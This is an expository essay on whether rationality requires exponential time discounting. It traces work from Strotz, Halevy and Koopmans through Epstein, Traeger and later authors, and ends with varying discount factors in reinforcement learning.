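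The argument covers only weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz pointed out that people may also care about the calendar date. He might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight does not change as the day approaches. He therefore let the utility function vary with the date in any way. People will still follow their earlier plans, provided the weights for distance are exponential.

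Strotz also didn't think that other discount functions were irrational. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with one's later self, as long as one takes the conflict into account. One can do so by binding oneself in advance, which he called precommitment, or by choosing only among plans that one will carry out. (Strotz precommitted by taking his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.) He suspected that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn from their parents and from social pressure to discount at a constant rate. That would explain why people discount at a constant rate, but it would not show that rationality requires it.

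### Any two conditions imply the third

Abandoning a plan violates dynamic consistency, and Halevy's result connects that condition to stationarity through time invariance. The proof is short. Write $(x,s) \sim_t (y,r)$ when a person on date $t$ is indifferent between receiving $x$ on date $s$ and $y$ on date $r$. Now take any two delays $j$ and $k$ and a later date $n$, and consider three statements:

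$$\begin{aligned} A &: \quad (x,\,j) \sim_0 (y,\,k) \\ B &: \quad (x,\,n+j) \sim_0 (y,\,n+k) \\ C &: \quad (x,\,n+j) \sim_n (y,\,n+k) \end{aligned}$$

In A and B the person judges today, with A about payments dated from today and B about the same payments moved $n$ days later. In C the person judges the later payments once date $n$ has come. Stationarity means that A holds exactly when B does, dynamic consistency that B holds exactly when C does, and time invariance that A holds exactly when C does. Any two of these equivalences imply the third. The argument doesn't depend on starting at date 0, so it proves the result for every pair of dates.

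It follows that nobody can violate exactly one of the conditions. People can satisfy exactly one, however, as three imaginary people show. Each chooses between 10 units of utility in a given year and 16 units the year after.

- Anna faces a dangerous operation at the end of 2030, which she has a two-in-three chance of surviving. Otherwise she discounts by 0.9 a year, so her factor from 2030 to 2031 is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and it is 0.9 from then on.
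- Ben discounts hyperbolically. He divides the value of anything k years away by 1 + k, so his weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whatever the year.
- Clara discounts by 0.9 a year when asked in 2030. By 2031 she is short of money, and she discounts by 0.5 a year.

| Choice | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2030: 10 in 2030 or 16 in 2031 | 10 (10 v 9.6) | 10 (10 v 8) | 16 (10 v 14.4) |
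| In 2030: 10 in 2031 or 16 in 2032 | 16 (6 v 8.64) | 16 (5 v 5.33) | 16 (9 v 12.96) |
| In 2031: 10 in 2031 or 16 in 2032 | 16 (10 v 14.4) | 10 (10 v 8) | 10 (10 v 8) |

Anna and Ben make the same choices in 2030, and both violate stationarity, because moving the two options back by a year reverses their ranking. When 2031 comes, Anna keeps to her plan but Ben abandons his. If Ben foresees this, he will give up as much as 0.33 units in 2030 to commit himself to waiting. Clara also abandons her plan, although her ranking is stationary on each date.

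Anyone who argues from dynamic consistency to stationarity therefore also needs to defend time invariance. Without that premise, Anna's case is a counterexample to the argument.

### Is time invariance a requirement of reason?

The best defence I can construct for a bare version of it is that a date, by itself, is no reason for anything.

 

In Anna's case, the danger of the operation matters, not the year 2030. If we count her chance of survival separately, her discount factor is 0.9 throughout and her ranking is stationary again. Likewise, the birthday drinker cares about champagne on a birthday, whatever the date. Once we remove such reasons from the discount factor, any remaining preference for one calendar year over another looks arbitrary. This defence has some force, but it supports stationarity only once we have fully described the outcomes and risks. It also does not cover people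 like Clara, whose attitude to delay changes over time. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz thinks that rationality hardly requires people to keep the same basic preferences.

A society that ranks futures for successive generations has a further reason to doubt stationarity. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, prove that if a ranking is continuous, stationary and sensitive to every improvement, the wellbeing of a finite number of early generations determines every strict comparison between streams of wellbeing that settle down. Suppose that wellbeing runs from 0 to 1, and that a society adds it up with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per generation. It prefers 0.6 forever to 0.4 forever. It still prefers the first stream if, after 18 generations, the first drops permanently to 0 and the second rises permanently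 to 1, because the discounted totals are about 5.10 and 4.90. A society that rejects this ranking can give up stationarity, but it must then also give up dynamic consistency or time invariance. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the problem often lies with time-invariant social preferences.

Dynamic consistency has critics as well. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a truly forward-looking person cares about their overall wellbeing in all future periods, including the pleasure or dread they will then feel about what lies ahead, and that such a person is bound to be inconsistent. Suppose a person's wellbeing this year is this year's utility plus 0.45 times next year's wellbeing, 0.45² times the wellbeing of the year after, and so on. Next year's utility then has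 a weight of 0.45. Utility two years away counts both directly and through next year's wellbeing, so its weight is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. The next two weights are 0.3645 and 0.32805, so the discount factor is 0.45 for the first year and 0.9 for every later one. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and people who discount this way abandon plans just as Ben does. If this person cared directly only about next year's wellbeing, the weights would be exponential.

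### Halevy's experiment

Most of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from questions that people answer on a single day. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Richard Thaler in which the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Other researchers found that some people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Such answers violate stationarity, but we can't tell from them whether the respondents resemble Anna or Ben.

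Halevy questioned first-year students at the University of British Columbia twice, during their weekly economics tutorials, so that collecting a later payment required no extra trip. At the first session, each student chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and then between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five. Four weeks later, the students chose again between $100 immediately and an amount a week later. For each list, Halevy recorded the amount at which a student began to prefer waiting. A student whose first two amounts match is stationary, one whose last two match is dynamically consistent, and one whose first and last match is time invariant. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice about weeks four and five would count. A random draw selected a few students to be paid from the $100 lists, and the others received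 payments from similar $10 lists.

In a second version, the gap was five weeks, the students did not know in advance that they would choose again, and only the later choice counted. The results for the $100 lists were similar:

| Conditions satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Only stationarity, like Clara | 21% | 20% |
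| Only dynamic consistency, like Anna | 13% | 5% |
| Only time invariance, like Ben | 10% | 10% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

About 48% of the students in the main experiment were dynamically consistent, or 60% if we ignore differences of a dollar. Anyone who inferred consistency from stationarity alone would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. Of the 12 who satisfied only time invariance, just 3 leaned towards the present as Ben does.

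Halevy offers two explanations for the students whose preferences changed with the date. Some may at first have doubted that the later payment would arrive, a situation like Anna's. Others, like Clara, may have run short of cash. Of the 25 students who refused every delayed amount in one of the lists that began with an immediate $100, only 4 made time-invariant choices. Neither explanation implies that the students were irrational. Even after allowing for both, Halevy found a substantial group whose choices were stationary but inconsistent.

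### Dinners on successive nights

Consistent planning does not require separability, the condition Koopmans needed to rule out a discount factor that varies with consumption. Strotz let utility at each date depend in any way on earlier and later consumption, and his condition for consistent plans stayed the same.

Suppose a woman gets 10 units of utility from an Italian dinner and 8 from a Thai one, but loses 4 if she had the same cuisine the night before. She ate at home last night, and she discounts by 0.9 a night. She is choosing the order of her first two dinners, and somebody else has already booked the third:

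| Third night | Italian, then Thai | Thai, then Italian | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 + 7.2 + 8.1 = 25.3 | 8 + 9 + 4.86 = 21.86 | Italian, then Thai |
| Thai | 10 + 7.2 + 3.24 = 20.44 | 8 + 9 + 6.48 = 23.48 | Thai, then Italian |

Her choice for the first two nights depends on a third dinner that both orders share, so she violates separability. No discounted sum of utilities for "Italian" and "Thai" can produce her ranking, but the ranking isn't odd. The theory's founders knew that preferences could work this way. Paul Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and the wine he would drink tomorrow could affect his choice between wine and milk today. Frederick and colleagues also quote Koopmans' admission that the assumption is not very realistic.

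The woman violates stationarity too. For tonight alone she prefers Italian to Thai, by 10 to 8, but if the same Italian dinner comes before both options, she prefers Thai, by 8 to 6. She is still dynamically consistent, because tonight she already agrees that Thai will be better after an Italian dinner. Schwarz uses a similar case, about someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, to show that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it seems. Her tastes will be the same tomorrow, but her past will be different. If time invariance compares only what lies ahead, it assumes that the past makes no difference. Schwarz concludes that Halevy assumed separability without noticing, although Halevy says that he did not restrict preferences in this way. Halevy's proof is still valid, but its premises are less plausible for people whose enjoyment depends on what came before.

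Habits have a similar effect over longer periods. In many economic models, utility depends on current consumption and on a habit built up by past consumption. Suppose the habit is half of the previous year's consumption, and utility is the square root of consumption above the habit. Someone who consumed 20 last year can choose between 20 then 30 and 30 then 20. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and counting only these two years, the rising sequence is worth about 7.19 and the falling one 6.48. Without the habit, the falling sequence would be worth more, at 9.50 compared with 9.40. A person can therefore prefer rising consumption even though they discount the future.

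Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that many people want good things to improve over time and to be spread out. In one question, people planned Saturday dinners for five weekends and chose whether to have a fancy French dinner on the first or the third. When that was the only treat, 89% chose the third weekend and 11% chose the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, 49% chose the first. At least 38% of respondents must therefore have changed their choice because of a dinner that both plans shared.

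### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of separability can reply that these examples describe the outcomes badly. Thai food for the second night running is a different experience from Thai food after Italian, so it should count as a different outcome. The woman then has four outcomes instead of two: Italian after something else (10), Italian again (6), Thai after something else (8) and Thai again (4). Her totals in the table are ordinary discounted sums of these utilities. Her choices no longer violate separability, because the two orders now lead to different outcomes on the third night.

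The reply is reasonable here because she does care about repetition, but it makes separability rule out less. If we include the whole past in every outcome, two programs that differ on the first night share no later outcomes. Separability then rules out nothing, because it applies only to programs with a common continuation.

The discount factor also loses its meaning, because a complete record of the past shows how many nights have passed. An Italian dinner on the third night contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the woman's total. It contributes the same amount if γ = 0.5 and the dinner's utility is 32.4, since 0.25 × 32.4 = 8.1. If we adjust every other utility in the same way, we can represent her ranking with any discount factor we like.

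Redescribing the outcomes also creates a problem for the proof. The theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues applies to people who can rank every program that eventually settles on one outcome. One such program is "Thai after something else" every night, which is impossible. A discounted sum may still represent the redescribed preferences, as it does the woman's, but the theorem no longer proves that one must.

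Separability constrains preferences only if we decide what to include in an outcome for reasons other than saving the axiom. If we add only last night's cuisine to tonight's outcome, separability still rules out a choice tonight that depends on dinner two nights ago. A modeller who adds the past to an agent's state also has to decide what to include.

### Mistakes or considered preferences?

Frederick and colleagues concluded in 2002 that the discounted sum had "little empirical support", after experiments had cast doubt on virtually every assumption behind it. But some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discount more in total when a researcher divides a delay into shorter intervals. This could explain why people seem to discount at higher rates over short delays. In his data, the rates for three successive eight-month intervals were about equal.

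Gauthier (2024), in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*, tested the discounted sum on actual purchases instead of hypothetical questions. The study covered two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households and assumed no particular utility function. No household fitted the model exactly. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the average was 0.80. At that level, the model can account for a household's purchases only if we treat the alternatives as 25% more expensive than they were. Most of the shortfall came from choices across time, where the average was 0.84, compared with 0.96 for choices within a single period.

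These figures do not show that constant discounting in particular fails, because the test also assumes separability and a constant value for an extra discounted dollar. It also treats purchases as consumption, although households can store coffee and sugar. The estimated discount factors average 0.877 per four-week period, which would make a benefit a year away worth less than a fifth of the same benefit now. Such steep discounting suggests that something besides impatience affects the estimates.

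A norm of rationality can be correct even if people violate it. Many people judge it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, but this does not count against the laws of probability, because many of those people see their mistake once they think about it. Frederick and colleagues find no such change of mind about discounting. People who learn that their dinner plans violate separability do not think they have made a mistake, and Frederick and colleagues doubt that they have. This is some evidence that people do not accept separability as a standard on reflection, though people can be wrong about what rationality requires.

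Some violations don't deserve this defence. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 82 students who preferred French food to Greek when they would want a French dinner, and 80% chose one month from now over two. When the choice also included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57% put the French dinner second. The same shift appeared when the other meal was dinner at home, which most people would have eaten anyway. A taste for improvement could explain the first shift, but in the second case the students gave different answers to almost the same choice, and no theory of rational preference has to accommodate both.

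People who change their plans also behave differently from people who like variety. In a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, which Frederick and colleagues describe, executive students could make all three papers due at the end of term. Many set themselves earlier deadlines, with penalties for lateness. They risked these penalties to prevent a change of mind that they expected, so they apparently regarded it as a problem. That supports the view that people hold themselves to a standard of dynamic consistency, but Anna and the woman who wants Thai food after Italian both meet this standard without a constant discount factor.

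## 1976 to 2024: what stationarity implies once outcomes are risky

Someone who takes a job or buys a house is choosing something like a lottery over programs, with a probability for each way that life might go. Stationarity is a much stronger condition when it covers such lotteries. Koopmans' five postulates place few restrictions on the aggregator, the function that combines today's utility with the utility of everything afterwards. If stationarity also applies to lotteries, the aggregator must be linear in the utility of what follows. The slope is the discount factor, which can still depend on what the person consumes today.

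### Epstein's theorem

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, proved this for a person who ranks all lotteries over endless programs of consumption. Write $(c, p)$ for consuming $c$ now and then facing the lottery $p$, with all its outcomes delayed by one period. Epstein makes four assumptions:

- Sensitivity: the person is not indifferent between all programs.
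- Stationarity: for some first outcome $c$, the person prefers $(c, p)$ to $(c, q)$ exactly when they prefer $p$ to $q$.
- Independence from the past: if this person prefers $(c, p)$ to $(c, q)$ for one first outcome $c$, they do so for every other.
- Expected utility: the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a continuous utility function $U$ on programs.

Stationarity and independence from the past are Koopmans' Postulates 4 and 3b, with lotteries in place of programs. The new ingredient is expected utility.

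Now fix a first outcome $c$, and let $y$ stand for any program that might follow it. The expected value of $U(c, y)$ ranks the lotteries that come after $c$. By stationarity, the expected value of $U(y)$ gives the same ranking. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries identically can differ only in their origin and unit, so there must be a number $v(c)$ and a positive number $\Gamma(c)$ with

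$$U(c, y) = v(c) + \Gamma(c)\,U(y).$$

Neither number depends on $y$. Both may depend on $c$, because the argument treats each first outcome separately. Epstein also shows that $\Gamma(c)$ must be below 1, since repeating an outcome with a larger factor would magnify differences in utility without limit. (Pitis later derived a similar recursion for agents that act.) Applying the equation again and again gives

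$$U(c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots) = v(c_0) + \Gamma(c_0)\,v(c_1) + \Gamma(c_0)\Gamma(c_1)\,v(c_2) + \cdots$$

Epstein's Theorem 1 states that preferences satisfy the four assumptions exactly when their utility function has this form, with $v$ and Γ continuous, Γ between 0 and 1, and $v(c)/(1-\Gamma(c))$ not constant in $c$. This ratio is the utility of consuming $c$ forever.

A person's ranking of programs can be stationary without risk but not with lotteries. Suppose that the utility of a program is the utility of its first outcome plus the square root of the utility of the rest. An outcome worth 2 in every period then has a total utility of 4, because 2 + √4 = 4. Outcomes worth 42 and 90 in every period have totals of 49 and 100. The ranking of programs without risk is stationary, because taking square roots doesn't change their order. Now suppose the person can choose between a coin toss over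 the programs worth 4 and 100 and the program worth 49 for certain. The person chooses the toss, which has an expected utility of 52. But if an outcome worth 2 is added before both options, the toss is worth 2 + (2 + 10)/2 = 8 and the certain program is worth 2 + 7 = 9, so the person refuses the toss. To rule out such reversals for every lottery, the square root has to be replaced by a linear function.

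Different choices of $v$ can represent the same preferences, but only with the same Γ, so the factor at each level of consumption depends only on the person's preferences. The factor at consumption level $c$ equals the factor $\alpha(c)$ that Beals and Koopmans defined for a person who consumes $c$ in every period.

These preferences are also impatient everywhere, whereas Koopmans had established impatience only for certain classes of programs. Write $R(c)$ for the utility of consuming $c$ forever. Having $c$ and then $d$, instead of $d$ and then $c$, changes total utility by

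$$\big(1-\Gamma(c)\big)\big(1-\Gamma(d)\big)\big(R(c) - R(d)\big),$$

whatever comes afterwards. This is positive whenever $c$ is the better outcome to have forever. Epstein takes the result as support for the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience. Unlike Anna's discounting for the risk of her operation, this impatience comes from ranking lotteries consistently, and it applies even to programs that are certain.

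### The extra assumption behind a constant factor

Epstein reduces Γ(c) to a single number γ by adding a fifth assumption, that how a person ranks lotteries over the first two periods does not depend on what they are certain to consume from the third period on. This assumption extends Koopmans' condition 3′a to lotteries. Given the other four assumptions, it holds exactly when $U$ is a discounted sum with a constant factor between 0 and 1 (Theorem 2).

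The reason is again the uniqueness of utility. The utility of $a$, then $b$, then the program $y$ is

$$U(a, b, y) = \big[v(a) + \Gamma(a)\,v(b)\big] + \Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)\,U(y).$$

If lotteries over $a$ and $b$ rank the same whatever $y$ is, then changing $y$ can change only the origin and unit of this function. This holds if $\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)$ is the same for every pair, which makes Γ constant. Otherwise $\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)$ must be a linear function of the expression in square brackets. Algebra then shows that either Γ is constant or $\Gamma(c) = 1 + \kappa v(c)$ for some number κ. In the second case, $v(c)/(1-\Gamma(c))$ equals $-1/\kappa$ for every $c$, so all outcomes are equally good when they last forever, which Theorem 1 excludes.

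The excluded case matters later. When $\Gamma(c) = 1 + \kappa v(c)$, the recursion becomes

$$U(c, y) + \frac{1}{\kappa} = \Gamma(c)\left(U(y) + \frac{1}{\kappa}\right),$$

so utility is a product of one term per period instead of a sum. Over an endless program, the product of all those factors below 1 is zero, and every program has the same utility. Over finitely many periods nothing goes wrong. The decision analyst Richard Meyer had worked out the finite case by 1976: if lotteries over the earlier periods rank the same whatever comes later, and lotteries over the later periods rank the same whatever came earlier, utility can be either a sum or a product.

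The fifth assumption has to cover two periods. If it required only that lotteries over the first period rank the same whatever comes later, the person from Koopmans' era whose discount factor is $1 - c/10$ would satisfy it, even though that factor is not constant. For that person $v(c) = -\Gamma(c)$, so the utility of the first outcome is $-\Gamma(c)$ times a positive number that depends only on the future.

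### A test for a varying factor

Suppose that low consumption has $v = 1$ and Γ = 0.9, and high consumption has $v = 4$ and Γ = 0.8. Consuming low forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and consuming high forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. Call the better future $y$ and the worse one $z$. A fair coin will decide both what this person consumes now and which future follows, and there are two ways to link them:

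| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | High, then $y$: 4 + 0.8 × 20 = 20 | Low, then $z$: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 15 |
| Mixed | High, then $z$: 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 | Low, then $y$: 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 | 15.5 |

Both lotteries give an even chance of high consumption now and an even chance of the better future. They differ only in whether the two occur together. This person prefers the mixed lottery and would accept up to a one-in-eleven chance of the worst program, low consumption forever, to get it.

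For any two first outcomes and any two futures, the matched lottery minus the mixed lottery is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Gamma(\text{high}) - \Gamma(\text{low})\big)\big(U(y) - U(z)\big).$$

The utilities of consumption in the first period cancel, so the test isolates the discount factor. If the factor is constant, the difference is zero. Conversely, suppose a person satisfies Epstein's four assumptions and one future is better than the other. If the person is indifferent for every pair of first outcomes, then Γ must be the same for every first outcome. The test can therefore replace the fifth assumption. Someone who becomes more patient when they consume more would choose the matched lottery.

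Neither choice looks like a mistake. The matched lottery is all or nothing, while the mixed one guarantees something good either now or later. It seems reasonable for a cautious person to care about this difference, but a constant discount factor requires them to ignore it.

Economists also have a practical reason to want a factor that falls as consumption rises. If the factor is constant and the return on investment does not shrink as more is invested, an economy's capital generally dwindles to nothing or grows without limit. Epstein shows that capital can stabilize if people are patient enough to save when poor and impatient enough to spend when rich. In one of his examples, each unit invested yields between 2 and 3 units, depending on luck, and the amount people invest eventually stays between 1 and 2. This stability helps modellers, but it does not show that anyone ought to have such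 preferences.

A preference for the mixed lottery is evidence of a varying discount factor only if the person satisfies Epstein's other assumptions. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) finds the same dislike of correlation in people who have a constant discount factor but do not maximize expected utility over whole programs. The paper starts from lotteries in which current consumption gives no information about later consumption, and defines correlation aversion as disliking any change that links the two. Such a link also lets the person learn about later consumption early, so their taste for early information affects the choice too.

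### Traeger's case for no time preference at all

A lottery in Epstein's model assigns probabilities to whole programs but doesn't specify when the person learns which program they have. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, had shown how to represent the preferences of people who care about this timing. For example, someone might want to hear tonight whether they will inherit money in ten years, even if they can do nothing with the news.

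Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, starts from their framework and argues that a fully rational person has γ = 1. The argument keeps the vNM axioms, dynamic consistency and separability for programs without risk, but assumes a finite horizon and adds a kind of risk aversion that the discounted sum leaves out. Suppose you are indifferent between two jobs that each last two years. One has a short holiday each year, and the other has a long holiday in the first year and none in the second. You are also offered a coin toss between a long holiday followed by a short one, and a short holiday followed by none. Anyone who maximizes an expected discounted sum must be indifferent between the toss and either job, because the expected totals are equal. Traeger thinks that many people would reasonably prefer either job to the toss, and calls this preference intertemporal risk aversion.

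The other two conditions are stationarity for lotteries and indifference to the timing of news that the person cannot use. Together with the rest, they leave only one way to value a risky total of utility $W$:

$$-\frac{1}{\xi}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\xi W}\big],$$

where ξ is above 0 and measures the aversion to risk. They also require that $W$ be an undiscounted sum.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, ξ = 0.1, and a coin toss decides whether next year's utility is 0 or 10, with nothing at stake this year. If the toss takes place next year, it will be worth about 3.80 then, or 3.42 now. If it takes place today, the possible utilities are first discounted to 0 and 9, and the gamble is worth about 3.52. The person would therefore prefer an early toss, even though the news is useless to them. This happens because discounting makes the gamble smaller, and the penalty for risk shrinks faster than the gamble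 does. The preference for early news would disappear if ξ fell to 0.09 next year, but then the person would be less averse to the same gamble next year than now, which violates stationarity. Unless ξ is zero, only γ = 1 satisfies both stationarity and indifference to early news.

So a person who discounts by 0.9 must either be neutral about intertemporal risk, pay for useless news, or let their attitude to risk depend on the date. Traeger regards paying for useless news as clearly irrational and sees no good normative argument for insisting on neutrality. In support, Traeger reports presenting the axiom of intertemporal risk aversion to several dozen audiences of economists and never getting more agreement on any other axiom. That suggests the aversion is permissible. To rule out time preference for everybody, though, Traeger would have to show that rationality requires the aversion, since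 a neutral person can satisfy all the other conditions with γ = 0.9.

The conclusion also depends on separability for programs without risk. The person in the correlation test violates it, and still discounts while disliking correlation, ranking lotteries in a stationary way, and having no interest in useless news. The conclusion depends on the finite horizon too. The exponential formula ranks lotteries by a product of one term per period, the case that Epstein's endless programs exclude. Traeger defends a finite horizon, arguing that nobody can predict the effects of a decision forever, and proposes counting only the periods that the decision foreseeably affects.

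Even with γ = 1, expected utility in the future can count for less. Suppose utility will be 4 or 6 next year and 0 or 10 the year after, each with even odds, and ξ is again 0.1. Both years have an expected utility of 5, but the formula gives them values of about 4.95 and 3.80. A discounted sum of expected utilities would need weights of 0.99 and 0.76 to match. The weights fall because the uncertainty grows, so a policy that reduces the uncertainty also raises the weight on the future. Traeger applies this to climate change, where it supports larger emissions cuts than a constant discount factor would.

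Other combinations of assumptions allow both approaches. In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) keep recursive preferences over an infinite horizon and require that a person never reject an option that leads to a better program in every possible outcome. Several popular recursive models fail this requirement, but Epstein's preferences, with their varying discount factor, meet it. So do preferences that discount the future, value early news, and apply the exponential formula one period at a time.

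### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Epstein and Traeger assume that people know the odds. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, drop this assumption and derive the probabilities from preferences, as Leonard Savage had done for choices without a time dimension. In their model, each option pays different amounts in different states of the world, such as one party or the other winning an election. They keep the separability condition for the first two periods, which Epstein had dropped, and strengthen stationarity by allowing the common outcome that delays two options to be uncertain and to enter at any date. Together with continuity and a condition that forbids choosing an option that is worse in every state, these axioms hold exactly when the person maximizes an expected discounted sum. The probabilities and the constant discount factor are then unique.

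Bastianello and Faro doubt their own stationarity axiom. In their example, a firm can invest in solar or carbon technology before an American election in 2021. Solar will bring a subsidy of 10 if the Democrats win, and carbon will bring 10 if the Republicans win. The manager thinks both results are equally likely and is indifferent between the two investments. Now suppose the subsidies would arrive in 2022 instead, and every firm will get a tax cut worth 7 in 2021 if the Republicans win. The axiom requires the manager to remain indifferent, because the tax cut is common to both options. But solar now brings the firm one payment whoever wins, while carbon brings both payments or nothing. This is the choice between mixed and matched lotteries again, and a prudent manager might well choose solar.

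They therefore also study a weaker axiom, under which a common uncertain outcome may be added only if it does not offset either option's later outcomes. The discount factor is still constant, but the weights on the two election results no longer have to add up to 1. Suppose the manager gives each result a weight of 0.4, has γ = 0.9, and measures utility in the same units as the payments. Before the delay, each technology is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. After the delay, solar pays at least 7 in 2021 values, and 9 if the Democrats win, so it is worth 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.8. Carbon pays 16 or nothing, so it is worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. With weights of 0.5, both would be worth 8 after the delay.

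People who do not trust any single set of probabilities can thus choose the mixed lottery even if their discount factor is constant. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2019), in *Ambiguity and endogenous discounting*, note that this distrust and a discount factor that falls with consumption both make people dislike outcomes that move together over time. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, suggests a way to tell the two apart. Someone may know how large their tax refund will be but not when it will come. If they take a bet to offset the uncertainty about timing, they must distrust the probabilities, because expected utility with a varying discount factor cannot explain that choice.

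Kochov also shows that Epstein's recursion does not depend on expected utility. He assumes only continuity, stationarity for uncertain programs, and tastes that do not change with the state of the world. These assumptions still imply that the value of a program without risk has the form $v(c) + \Gamma(c)U(y)$. The discount factor $\Gamma(c)$ can still vary with consumption, and only a condition like separability makes it constant.

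### Rewards that arrive at a random time

Separability does not apply when there is only one reward. In 1982, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein studied preferences over dated rewards, such as $100 in a week. They assumed that more is better, that earlier is better, and that delaying two rewards by the same time does not change their ranking. With continuity, these conditions imply a value of $u(x)e^{-rt}$ for a reward $x$ after a delay $t$, which is exponential discounting. But any positive rate $r$ can represent the same preferences if $u$ is adjusted to match. For example, a person with utility $u$ and a yearly factor of 0.9 ranks all dated rewards exactly as a person with utility $u^2$ and a factor of 0.81 does. In Koopmans' setting, the factor is unique because people make trade-offs between several outcomes in the same program.

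Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, extend the result to rewards that arrive at a random time $T$. They strengthen stationarity so that adding the same random delay to both options does not change their ranking, as long as the delay is independent of the two arrival times. They do not assume expected utility. The value of a reward must then be

$$u(x)\,e^{-r\Phi(T)},$$

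where $\Phi(T)$ is the certain delay that the person considers as good as $T$. Their main theorem shows that $\Phi(T)$ is always a weighted average of terms of the form

$$K_a(T) = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{aT}\big],$$

with different values of $a$. (For $a = 0$, the term is the average delay.) Ordinary expected discounting uses a single term with a negative $a$. In general, it is as if the person had several discount rates in mind, found the certain delay that each one implies, and averaged those delays. For delays that are certain, all these people discount exponentially.

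Expected discounting and an equal average of $K_1$ and $K_{-1}$ can rank random delays very differently. Suppose you can have $1,000 in one day for certain, or take a 99% chance of getting it immediately and a 1% chance of waiting 100 days. In a second choice, you can have it in 99 days for certain, or take a 1% chance of getting it immediately and a 99% chance of waiting 100 days. Within each choice, both options have the same average delay. Expected discounting always favours the gamble, because the gain from an early arrival outweighs the loss from an equally late one. But a person might reasonably take the certain day in the first choice, to avoid a long wait, and the gamble in the second, for a chance to avoid one. The equal average of $K_1$ and $K_{-1}$ produces these answers. It treats the first gamble as a certain delay of about 47.7 days, which is worse than one day, and the second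 as about 52.3 days, which is better than 99.

People's choices are mixed in practice too. An earlier version of the paper, *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), cites an experiment by Patrick DeJarnette and colleagues in which people made five choices between random delays. Only 2.9% of participants always took the riskier option, and only 12.4% always avoided it.

Mu and colleagues connect their stationarity condition to Halevy's argument. The condition follows from time invariance and a form of dynamic consistency in which the person faces the same two options whatever the delay turns out to be. A stronger form covers cases where the delay also affects the options. For example, a traveller may have to choose between a train and a flight before knowing the day of the trip, when journey times vary from day to day. If they would prefer the train on every possible day, the stronger form requires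 them to prefer it when booking in advance. Together with time invariance, this requirement leaves only a single term $K_a$ and rules out the mixed answers about the $1,000. It still allows a positive $a$, so a traveller can satisfy all these conditions and prefer a certain delay to a gamble with the same average delay.

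## 2017 to 2019: Pitis's axioms for agents that act

The people in the models so far rank futures but take no actions that affect them. Agents in reinforcement learning do act, and researchers in that field were already using varying discount factors for practical reasons before anyone asked whether a rational agent's discount factor could vary.

### A factor for each transition

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2017, proposed a factor $\gamma(s,a,s')$ between 0 and 1 for every transition from a state $s$, through an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. Each reward is then multiplied by all the factors on the way to it:

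$$R_1 + \gamma_1 R_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 R_3 + \cdots$$

She wanted to separate the description of an environment from the description of a task. For example, an office robot that has to reach the kitchen and another that has to reach the conference room can use the same model of the building.

In White's simplest example, an agent moves left or right along a row of three positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent moves right from the third position. Programmers usually represent the ending with an extra state in which nothing more happens, and then put the agent back at the start by hand. White instead has the last move lead back to the first position, with a discount factor of 0 on that transition and 1 on all the others. Always moving right from the first position therefore has a value of −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, because the 0 removes all rewards after the third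 step. The 0 has to be attached to the transition, because if it were attached to the first position, moving left from the second position would end the task too.

We can read a discount factor between 0 and 1 as the probability that a task continues. If a task stops with probability 0.2 after some step, and nothing counts once it has stopped, the future is worth 0.8 times what it would be worth if the task were sure to continue. White uses this equivalence for options, which are sub-tasks with their own stopping rules, by setting the factor for arriving in a state to 1 minus the probability of stopping there.

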